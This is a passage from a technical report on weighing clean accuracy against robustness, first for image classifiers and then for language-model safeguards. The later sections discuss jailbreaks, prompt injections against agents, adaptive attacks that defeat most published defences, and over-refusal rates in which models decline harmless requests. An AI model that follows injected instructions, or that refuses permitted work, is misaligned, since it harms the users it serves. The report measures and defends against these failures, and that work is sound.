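can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ used earlier. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5 and f answers "cat" in 90% of draws, R is 0.64.

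To prove this for two labels, suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance δ. Of all the classifiers that answer "cat" with probability p_A around the original image, the one that does worst at the new position has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. It answers "cat" there with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which is above one half as long as δ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The others do at least as well, so the proof holds for any network. It covers every attack within that distance, including those nobody has invented yet and those by someone who knows the noise distribution.

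Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one stated. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

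More noise increases the radius R but also makes the base classifier's predictions less consistent, which lowers p_A. With two labels, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58. If σ rises to 1.0 and p_A falls to 0.70, the radius is only 0.52. The guarantees also cover only small changes. An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, alters each colour value by about a third of one level.

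L1, the simplest of the four noise defences tested on VGG19, adds the same kind of noise to the image but runs the network only once. If it took a majority vote over many runs, it would be a smoothed classifier and the theorem would apply. At the chosen σ of 4.09 brightness levels, a photograph that VGG19 labels correctly in 98% of draws would then have a guaranteed radius of 8.4 levels. This radius covers a change of 8 levels to a single colour value, but little more. The smallest σ in the table corresponds to 64 levels. L1 kept its high quality partly because its noise was weak, and noise that weak can't guarantee much. The theorem gives no radius for L+ or RPENN, which add noise only to the weights.

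Certification also takes many runs, because the evaluator has to estimate p_A. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933. For a two-label classifier with σ = 0.5, that guarantees a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius grows to about 1.9.

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are not directly comparable, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy (apart from the small chance of an estimation error) and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* uses certified accuracy as a cautious substitute for robust accuracy, which is generally too hard to compute exactly. The 49% for ImageNet is not necessarily worse than the 80% or more that RPENN reached against most attacks, because those attacks targeted only the undefended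 VGG19.

### Scores on RobustBench and in recent papers

The RobustBench leaderboard scores every model with AutoAttack under the same limits, so we can use it to follow the conflict between quality and efficacy over time. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, except that TRADES used 0.031. The rows up to 2020 are from the leaderboard as it stood at the end of that year, and the later ones are from Pang and colleagues. All the networks are wide residual networks (WRNs), labelled by depth and width.

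| Model | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | WRN-28-10 | none | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training (2018) | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (2019) | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Best without extra data (2020) | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Best with extra data (2020) | WRN-70-16 | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
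| Gowal and others (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| TRADES with squared error (2022) | WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| TRADES with squared error (2022) | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.6% | 63.7% |

Extra data made the largest difference. The two best models of 2020 used the same network design, but the one trained on additional images was 5.8 points more accurate on clean images and 8.7 points more robust. Since both scores rose together, at least some of the earlier losses were avoidable.

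Generated images also help, even when the generator has learned only from the original training set, which suggests that ordinary adversarial training makes poor use of its data. With a million generated images, Pang and colleagues could lower β from 6 to 3 and raise clean accuracy from 86.6% to 88.6%, while robust accuracy stayed near 61%. Lowering β to 2 added another 0.7 points of clean accuracy but reduced robust accuracy by 0.8 points, so the conflict was smaller but still there. Their larger network had 0.5 points higher clean accuracy and 2.2 points higher robust accuracy than the smaller one.

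The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attacker's limit. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2 levels per colour value if the change is spread evenly. Under that limit, the best model on RobustBench in 2020 had a clean accuracy of 94.7% and a robust accuracy of 80.5%. The undefended model's clean accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher, at 94.8%, but it was a smaller model and had no extra data, so the comparison favours the defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) aims to make comparisons fairer by adding ordinary models to robustness results. It finds that the most recent robust models are closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones but still well short of it, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In 2022, the most robust CIFAR-100 model from Pang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 64.0% and a robust accuracy of 33.7%.

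The highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list, is 71.1%, for a WRN-70-16 from 2023. The list includes no later models, so the current record may well be higher. It also omits clean accuracies, so a reader can't tell how much clean accuracy fell as robust accuracy rose.

Small networks have improved less. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports 82.6% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy for its method on an 18-layer network. Pang and colleagues had reached 83.8% and 49.6% on a similar network three years earlier. The 2025 paper also tested a competing method, ReBAT, with the attacker's limit raised to 10/255 for part of training. Clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

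Developers can also recover clean accuracy by taking a weighted average of the probabilities from two networks, one accurate and one robust. Suppose the accurate network has a weight of 0.2 and the robust one 0.8. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.45, but the accurate network gives "cat" 0.95. The average for "cat" is then 0.55, so the combined prediction is correct. Under attack, the accurate network may give "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust network still gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.30, the average for "cat" is 0.56, and the combined prediction is still correct.

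In general, if the accurate network has weight w, the attacker can't change the mixture's label as long as the robust network's lead for the right answer stays above w/(1 − w), which is 0.25 here. Mixing works well when the robust network is confident in its right answers, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong about a clean image. If its lead under attack is small, the accurate network's wrong output will often make the mixture wrong too.

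## Choosing between defences with two numbers

Every noise level on VGG19 and every value of β in TRADES gives a different pair of scores, and a user has to pick one. For example, two settings of RPENN both use 127 noisy copies of VGG19. Setting A has a noise level λ of 0.03, a quality of 1.00 and an efficacy of 0.68 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Setting B has a λ of 0.17, a quality of 0.97 and an efficacy of 0.85, so it does better than A on attacked photographs but worse on ordinary ones.

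### Dominance

One defence dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. Against Carlini–Wagner, B dominates the noisier setting λ = 0.33, which has a quality of 0.91 and an efficacy of 0.82, so a user who faces only that attack has no reason to use λ = 0.33. Against L-BFGS, however, λ = 0.33 has an efficacy of 0.73 and B only 0.56, so neither dominates. A user who expects several attacks should discard a setting only if another matches or exceeds its quality and efficacy against every attack.

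The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes it as a way to show the compromise between accuracy and robustness. A and B are both on the frontier for Carlini–Wagner, so dominance doesn't determine which is better.

The comparison should also include simple baselines. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) uses two. The first is the undefended model, and any defence worth considering must be more robust than it. The second is a model trained and tested with every feature that the attacker could change set to zero, so no permitted attack can affect it. A practical defence must be more accurate than this model. On the TwitterBot data set, the second model was almost as accurate as the undefended one, which left little room for another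 defence to improve on it. The second baseline is not available for image classifiers when the attacker may change every pixel, because zeroing every pixel would leave nothing to classify.

### A minimum quality

Potdevin and colleagues first required a minimum quality, then looked for high worst-case efficacy. This rule suits a user who can't accept more than a certain loss on ordinary inputs, but it can let a tiny difference on one attack outweigh large differences on the others.

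For a quality above 0.99, Potdevin and colleagues chose seven copies with λ = 0.05, whose worst-case efficacy is 0.090, against L-BFGS. In Nowotka's tables, 127 copies with the same λ have a worst case of 0.089. The larger ensemble has at least the same quality and is more effective against DeepFool (0.88 instead of 0.79) and the basic iterative method (0.94 instead of 0.88). Someone who chose strictly by the worst case would lose these gains for a difference of 0.001. Choosing seven copies is reasonable because Potdevin and colleagues asked only for a "high" worst case, and seven copies need about an eighteenth of the computation. But a user who doesn't mind the extra computation should treat such close worst cases as a tie and compare efficacy against the other attacks.

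### The expected-accuracy rule

If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the expected share of correct answers is

(1 − p)Q + pE

where Q is quality and E is efficacy. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs are Carlini–Wagner attacks. A gets 950 + 34 = 984 inputs right, and B gets about 921.5 + 42.5 = 964. If 200 are attacks, A gets 936 right and B gets 946.

The two settings break even when B's extra correct answers on attacks make up for its extra errors on clean images:

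p = (Q_A − Q_B) / [(Q_A − Q_B) + (E_B − E_A)] = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.17) = 15%

B is better only if attacks make up more than 15% of inputs, far more than most systems are likely to receive.

This treats all errors as equally bad. If a successful attack is k times as bad as an ordinary error, the efficacy difference is multiplied by k. With k = 10, the threshold is 0.03/(0.03 + 1.7), or about 1.7%. The threshold also depends on the attack. Against L-BFGS, A's efficacy is 0.032 and B's is 0.56, so with k = 1 the threshold is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.528), or about 5.4%.

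These thresholds are imprecise because Nowotka's tables round most scores to two decimal places. A quality of "1.00" means anything above 0.995, and "0.97" means 0.965 to 0.975, so the true difference could be between 0.020 and 0.035. If we also account for rounding in the efficacies, the 15% threshold could be between 10% and 18%, the 1.7% threshold between 1.1% and 2.1%, and the 5.4% threshold between 3.6% and 6.3%.

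The 15% threshold also depends on the filtered test set, because quality covers only the 70% of photographs that VGG19 labels correctly. If A and B do equally well on the other 30%, B's loss on all clean photographs is about 2.1 points instead of 3, and the threshold drops to 11%.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats p, the share of attacks among the inputs, as fixed, even though an attacker decides how many altered images to send and how to make them. L-BFGS examples fool A about 97% of the time, so an attacker who learned this would use L-BFGS, and the relevant threshold would be 5.4% instead of 15%. The high success rate might also attract more attacks, which would raise p.

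A user who can't estimate p can compare the worst loss from each choice. B gives three fewer correct answers per 100 inputs than A if there are no attacks, and A gives 53 fewer than B if every input is an L-BFGS example. If the user can put an upper limit on p, B has the smaller worst loss when that limit is above about 11%, twice the break-even point.

All these efficacies were measured on fixed adversarial examples. Suppose an adaptive attack reduced them to 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B. The threshold would rise to 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%. If the attack reduced both to zero, B would never be worth its loss of quality. The formula is therefore reliable only if the efficacies are. The share of images that survive every attack on the defended model is a better input than a score on fixed examples.

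### Using the whole curve

Comparing only A and B leaves out better options between them. The table lists the settings with 127 copies that each have the highest expected accuracy for some value of p, under the Carlini–Wagner attack and with equal costs.

| λ | Quality | Efficacy | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (A) | 1.00 | 0.68 | below 7% |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 7% to 25% |
| 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 25% to 50% |
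| 0.17 (B) | 0.97 | 0.85 | above 50% |

B beats A when p is above 15%, but it beats all the alternatives only when more than half of the inputs are attacks. Rounding has an even larger effect here because neighbouring settings differ by only 0.01 in quality, so the 7% could be anything from 0% to 11%.

Curves also make comparisons between defences fairer. A single noisy copy with λ = 0.09 has a quality of 0.97 and an efficacy of 0.71. The ensemble has the same quality at λ = 0.17, where its efficacy is 0.85, so the benefit of voting at that quality is 14 points. Testing both at λ = 0.03 would have made the benefit appear to be only 8 points, with some of it showing up as higher quality.

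### Combined scores

Many papers reduce clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R to a single score. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses the expected-accuracy formula with p fixed at 0.5, under the name weighted robust accuracy. Its method, B-MTARD, trains a small network to imitate two others, one accurate and one robust. On CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, B-MTARD has a clean accuracy of 88.2%, a robust accuracy of 47.4% and a score of 67.8%. An undefended network, with accuracies of 94.6% and 0%, scores 47.3%. But if errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally bad, the undefended network has the higher expected accuracy when attacks make up less than about 12% of inputs.

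Other papers use the harmonic mean:

H = 2CR / (C + R)

Researchers have more than once proposed scoring defences by the harmonic mean of clean accuracy (C) and robust accuracy (R). *Defensive Few-shot Learning* (2019) adapted a weighted version from information retrieval, F_β = (1 + β²)CR / (β²C + R), where a β below 1 favours clean accuracy. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues wrote in *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that no well-defined metric captured the trade-off, and proposed the same formula as the harmonic robustness score. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) calls it the natural-robustness ratio.

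Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, prefer the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean because it penalises models that give up robustness to raise clean accuracy. For small changes, one point of robust accuracy (R) counts as much as (C/R)² points of clean accuracy (C). At C = 84% and R = 52%, that is 2.6 points, the same weighting as in the expected-accuracy formula with p = 72%. At C = 60% and R = 25%, it is 5.8 points, equivalent to p = 85%. The harmonic mean therefore gives robustness the weight it would deserve if most inputs were attacks, or if attacks were rarer but much more harmful.

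The ordinary and harmonic means can rank the same two defences in opposite order. The first pair below, MMA and SOVR, are variants of adversarial training. Their results come from *Robust Alignment* (2026), which reports both means and measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. The second pair comes from Takahashi and colleagues, who used the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Joint distillation is their own method.

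| Defence | Clean | Robust | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 60.6% | 18.4% | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| SOVR | 52.1% | 24.3% | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| B-MTARD | 89.5% | 49.3% | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Joint distillation | 84.0% | 53.5% | 68.8 | 65.4 |

B-MTARD and joint distillation each rank higher than the other on the score their own designers use. Neither result is wrong, but each depends on a judgement about how much robustness is worth. SOVR overtakes MMA in expected accuracy when p reaches 59%, and joint distillation overtakes B-MTARD when p reaches 57%.

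Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, proposed a ratio instead. Their defence efficiency score is

Δd / (Δt + 0.002)

where Δd is the gain in the share of adversarial examples that fail to fool the model, and Δt is the loss of clean accuracy. The 0.002 keeps random variation from making the denominator negative when the loss is close to zero. Applied to the two RPENN settings, the score is about 27 for B and between 97 and 340 for A, depending on how A's quality was rounded. The harmonic mean prefers B, by 0.91 to 0.81.

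The efficiency score is biased towards defences with almost no loss, even if they gain very little. A defence that gains one point with no loss would score 5, while one that gains 30 points with a loss of 6 would score 4.8. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by varying each defence's strength and averaging the scores over a chosen range. Their own defence, which randomly switches between parallel versions of parts of a network, averaged 35.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.4 for adversarial training and 6.2 for Gaussian noise.

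*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses an even simpler ratio, R/C. A model that guesses at random has the same accuracy on clean and altered images, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The paper notes this and compares models by this ratio only when their clean accuracy is similar.

Expected accuracy seems the most useful of these scores, because users can substitute their own estimates of p and the cost ratio. Papers that report a combined score should also report the two numbers behind it, so that readers can recalculate it.

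### When a difference could be due to chance

Quality and efficacy are both proportions, so the usual 95% interval for a measured score x on n images is

x ± 1.96 · √(x(1 − x)/n)

The table applies this to the two RPENN settings, with n = 35,104. It treats the rounded scores as exact, except for A's quality, where it uses 0.995, the lowest value that rounds to 1.00.

| Score | Setting A | Setting B |
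|---|---|---|
| Quality | at least 0.994 | 0.968 to 0.972 |
| Efficacy, Carlini–Wagner | 0.675 to 0.685 | 0.846 to 0.854 |
| Efficacy, L-BFGS | 0.030 to 0.034 | 0.555 to 0.565 |

If these intervals were the only uncertainty, the 15% break-even point would lie between about 14% and 16%. Rounding widens that range to between 10% and 18%, so reporting a third decimal place would narrow the range more than adding photographs would.

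The formula is unreliable for small samples with scores near 1. If a defended model labels 100 out of 100 images correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true quality could easily be as low as 0.97. To show with 95% confidence that quality is above 0.99, an evaluator needs to test at least 299 images and find no errors.

It also assumes that errors on different photographs are independent, which may not be true for a randomised defence. If the noise were independent for every photograph, repeated quality scores for a single RPENN copy at λ = 0.33 would normally agree to within about 0.002, but they differed by as much as three points. Each run probably used one set of noisy weights for all the photographs, so a bad set lowered the whole run's score.

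In that case, the evaluator should calculate the interval from the spread between runs, which requires more than one run. Suppose five runs give qualities of 0.966, 0.968, 0.970, 0.972 and 0.974. The mean is 0.970, with a margin of about ±0.004, twice what the formula gives for one run on 35,104 photographs. For large ensembles such as B, though, the variation between runs is probably small.

A one-point difference in quality may be due to chance if the models were tested on too few images. If one model scores 0.98 and another 0.97 on separate sets of images, each set needs about 1,900 images before the difference exceeds the 95% margin of error. Fewer are usually enough if both models are tested on the same images. For example, about 770 shared images are enough if the second model gets 1.5% of them wrong that the first got right, and 0.5% right that the first got wrong.

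On a fixed set of 1,000 images, the strength of the evidence from a one-point difference also depends on how many images the two models disagree on. Suppose the second model gets 15 images wrong that the first got right, and 5 right that the first got wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If the counts are 30 and 20, the difference is still one point, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. This test requires the result for each image. It also works for efficacy, including with adaptive attacks, if the evaluator pairs the altered images that came from the same original.

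A one-point difference on VGG19's 35,104 photographs is 351 images, well beyond sampling error even without pairing. Many published differences are much smaller. On CIFAR-10, joint distillation is 0.13 points more robust under Carlini–Wagner than the older method it extends, which is 13 images if both figures come from the standard 10,000 test images. That difference would exceed the 95% margin only if the two networks differed in correctness on fewer than about 44 images, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks. Takahashi and colleagues also don't report how much results vary between training runs.

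*Robust Alignment* reports a spread over three runs. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, its method RAAT has a clean accuracy of 83.69 ± 0.27%, and the best competing method has 83.42 ± 0.21%. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference of 0.27 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the best of many settings adds a further bias, because the winner is often one whose score was lucky. Potdevin and colleagues tried 175 combinations of λ and ensemble size for RPENN. On 35,104 photographs, a setting with a true quality of 0.9895 has nearly a one-in-five chance of passing a 0.99 floor. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one half of the images and reporting its quality and efficacy on the other half.

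## The same two measures for language-model safeguards

A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and returns text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making chemical weapons, and often add safeguards that check the prompts and answers. Two kinds of attack on these systems are common. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt meant to make the model break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user.

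For language-model safeguards, quality means the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Safeguards reduce it mostly through wrongful refusal (also called over-refusal), when the model declines a request it should have answered. Efficacy is the share of attacks that the defended model stops, or one minus the attack success rate.

### What changes when the answer is text

A photograph of a cat has one correct label, but a question about household chemicals has many good answers, and an answer to a dangerous question can range from useless to complete. A person or another model therefore has to grade the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list the points that a detailed answer to each forbidden question would contain, then score answers against the list. The attack success rate depends on the score that counts as harmful, so an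 answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's can be a success under one threshold and a failure under a higher one.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that a grader is itself a model that adversarial text can fool. One of their automated attacks learned to raise its score without achieving anything that mattered, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

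A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, unlike an altered photograph, so its author can write anything. Evaluators therefore limit the attacker's effort rather than the distance from an original, usually by capping the number of attempts. VentureBeat gives figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

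Finally, the undefended model already refuses some attacks. Efficacy for images counts only attacks that fool the undefended model, but tests of language models usually include every attack, so a high score may be partly due to the undefended model. If a model refuses 90% of attacks and a safeguard raises this to 95%, the safeguard has stopped only half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

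### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are two language models that guard a third. To train them, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example requests and answers for each kind. One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the guarded model's answer as it is produced and can stop the answer partway.

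Of a set of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, the model refused 14% without the classifiers and over 95% with them. If the classifiers only add refusals, they stopped at least 81 of every 86 attempts that would have got through, an efficacy of about 94% against these fixed attacks.

The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Some of those requests may have been real attempts at misuse, so the rise in wrongful refusals could be smaller. Requests that the classifiers let through get the same answer as before, so the added refusals are the only loss of quality, apart from any delay. Under the break-even rule for choosing between defences, the classifiers are worth having if attacks make up more than about 0.5% of requests, assuming a successful attack is as harmful as a refusal. If it is 1,000 times as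 harmful, the threshold falls to about 5 in a million. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, with prizes of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the team ran this test on an earlier prototype that refused far more requests, so the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points don't measure the efficacy and quality of the same system.

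### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

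The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute is measured relative to the older classifiers, not to the guarded model.

| System | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
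| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version saves a great deal of compute, but the improvement in quality is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%. The final version uses the least compute, though both intermediate systems refused less often.

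The evidence on robustness is also limited because the counts are small. Even if the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that the newest had at most one of the 14 serious jailbreaks found across the two. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions changed between tests. The results also depend on who the attackers are. No participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

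Safeguards with the same average refusal rate can also affect some groups of users more than others. In a separate comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At this setting, the probe stopped nearly as many recorded jailbreaks as a classifier that needs much more compute, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which a chemist would notice even if most users didn't.

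### Agents and AgentDojo

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send e-mails or book travel. Its usefulness is easier to measure, because software can often check whether it finished the user's task. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an injected one. It uses three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
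- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the injected task.

Suppose an agent faces 100 security cases and completes only the user's task in 60, only the attacker's in 15, both in 10 and neither in 15. The attack success rate is 25%, so the agent stops 75% of attacks, but its utility under attack is 60%. Utility under attack is closer to efficacy as defined for images, which also requires the right answer.

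Other papers define utility under attack slightly differently. *AgentDyn* (2026) and *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) define it as the share of user tasks completed, without stating any condition about the attacker's task. By that definition, the agent in the example would score 70%.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. Before additional training, attacks succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the model completed just 24.9% of user tasks under attack. One round of training improved these figures to 0.9% and 31.8%. A second round reduced attack success to zero and utility to 28.2%, but it may have changed very little. The margins of error for the two utility scores overlap. The percentages are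 consistent with a test of 330 cases, and zero successes in 330 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.9%.

Some defences make agents less useful without refusing anything. *AgentDyn*, which tests ten defences, found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation and so completed a much smaller share of their tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both benchmarks to test a guard in front of an agent's tools, *AgentDyn* also includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would resist all injections but fail tasks that depend on the helpful ones.

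### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapt to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% for the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks always succeeded against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks.

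The table gives their AgentDojo results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The first two defences reword the prompt to emphasise the user's request, and the others try to detect injections. The usefulness scores cover all 97 tasks, and the attack success rates cover a sample of 80 security cases (slightly fewer for Protect AI).

| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
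|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the fixed attack. Under adaptive attack, MELON is hardly better than Model Armor, which seemed almost useless against the fixed one. PIGuard does best under adaptive attack, but most attacks still succeed, and the agent completes only 38 tasks with it instead of 72.

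The fixed attack was even less informative about GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting, which didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. This is the most favourable result for a low-overhead defence, though Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget could do much better against this model.

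They also held a competition with over 500 participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the competition shared with the automated search, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence's strength. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because they had learned from earlier attempts, rather than because PromptGuard helped the attackers that much.

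The twelve defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such a defence can have very high efficacy by design, but it suits only some tasks and noticeably reduces usefulness. The study aimed to find out whether attackers can break a defence, not how much the defence slows them down. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. This difference might matter to a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

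### Both numbers in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. Many cards give both measures for plain requests, meaning those with no attempt to disguise harmful intent. Anthropic reported in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 that the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of forbidden requests and refused 0.08% of harmless ones. In newer models, a gain on one measure can still come with a loss on the other. Anthropic reports that, in cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

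OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives an example from biology. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first test on the model alone. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, ran the second test, BioTIER, on the model with safeguards.

| Test | Harmful requests handled safely, Sol → Astra | Harmless requests answered, Sol → Astra |
|---|---|---|
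| OpenAI, most severe requests | 94.3% → 99.8% | 98.9% → 97.8% |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | 66.2% → 82.9% | 99.0% → 95.3% |

Wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's test, a change OpenAI calls a slight regression, and rose from 1% to 4.7% in BioTIER. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes Astra as better on both measures across its general safety tests, but a biologist would get more refusals than before. These rates are much higher than the 0.05% for Anthropic's newest classifiers, mainly because that figure comes from ordinary traffic, which contains few biology questions close to the forbidden ones. Wrongful refusal rates are comparable only when measured on the same set of requests.

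For jailbreaks, the two numbers often come from different configurations. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests on Astra without its production safeguards, while BioTIER's 95.3% was measured with safeguards. OpenAI separately reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. How often a model wrongly refuses ordinary users also depends on the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, so each version needs its own pair of numbers. The developer's instructions before the conversation can matter too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where it receives safety instructions, than through the API without them.

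In cybersecurity, whether a refusal is wrongful can depend on who is asking. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. Astra's quality on this task is therefore close to zero for a legitimate security researcher without that access, but refusing the same request from a criminal counts towards efficacy.

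In OpenAI's own automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for Sol. In a test by Gray Swan, a security company, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports similar progress at Anthropic, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but it gives no completion rate alongside Astra's injection results, so readers can't tell how much of Astra's improvement, if any, came from an agent that more often stops or ignores useful instructions.
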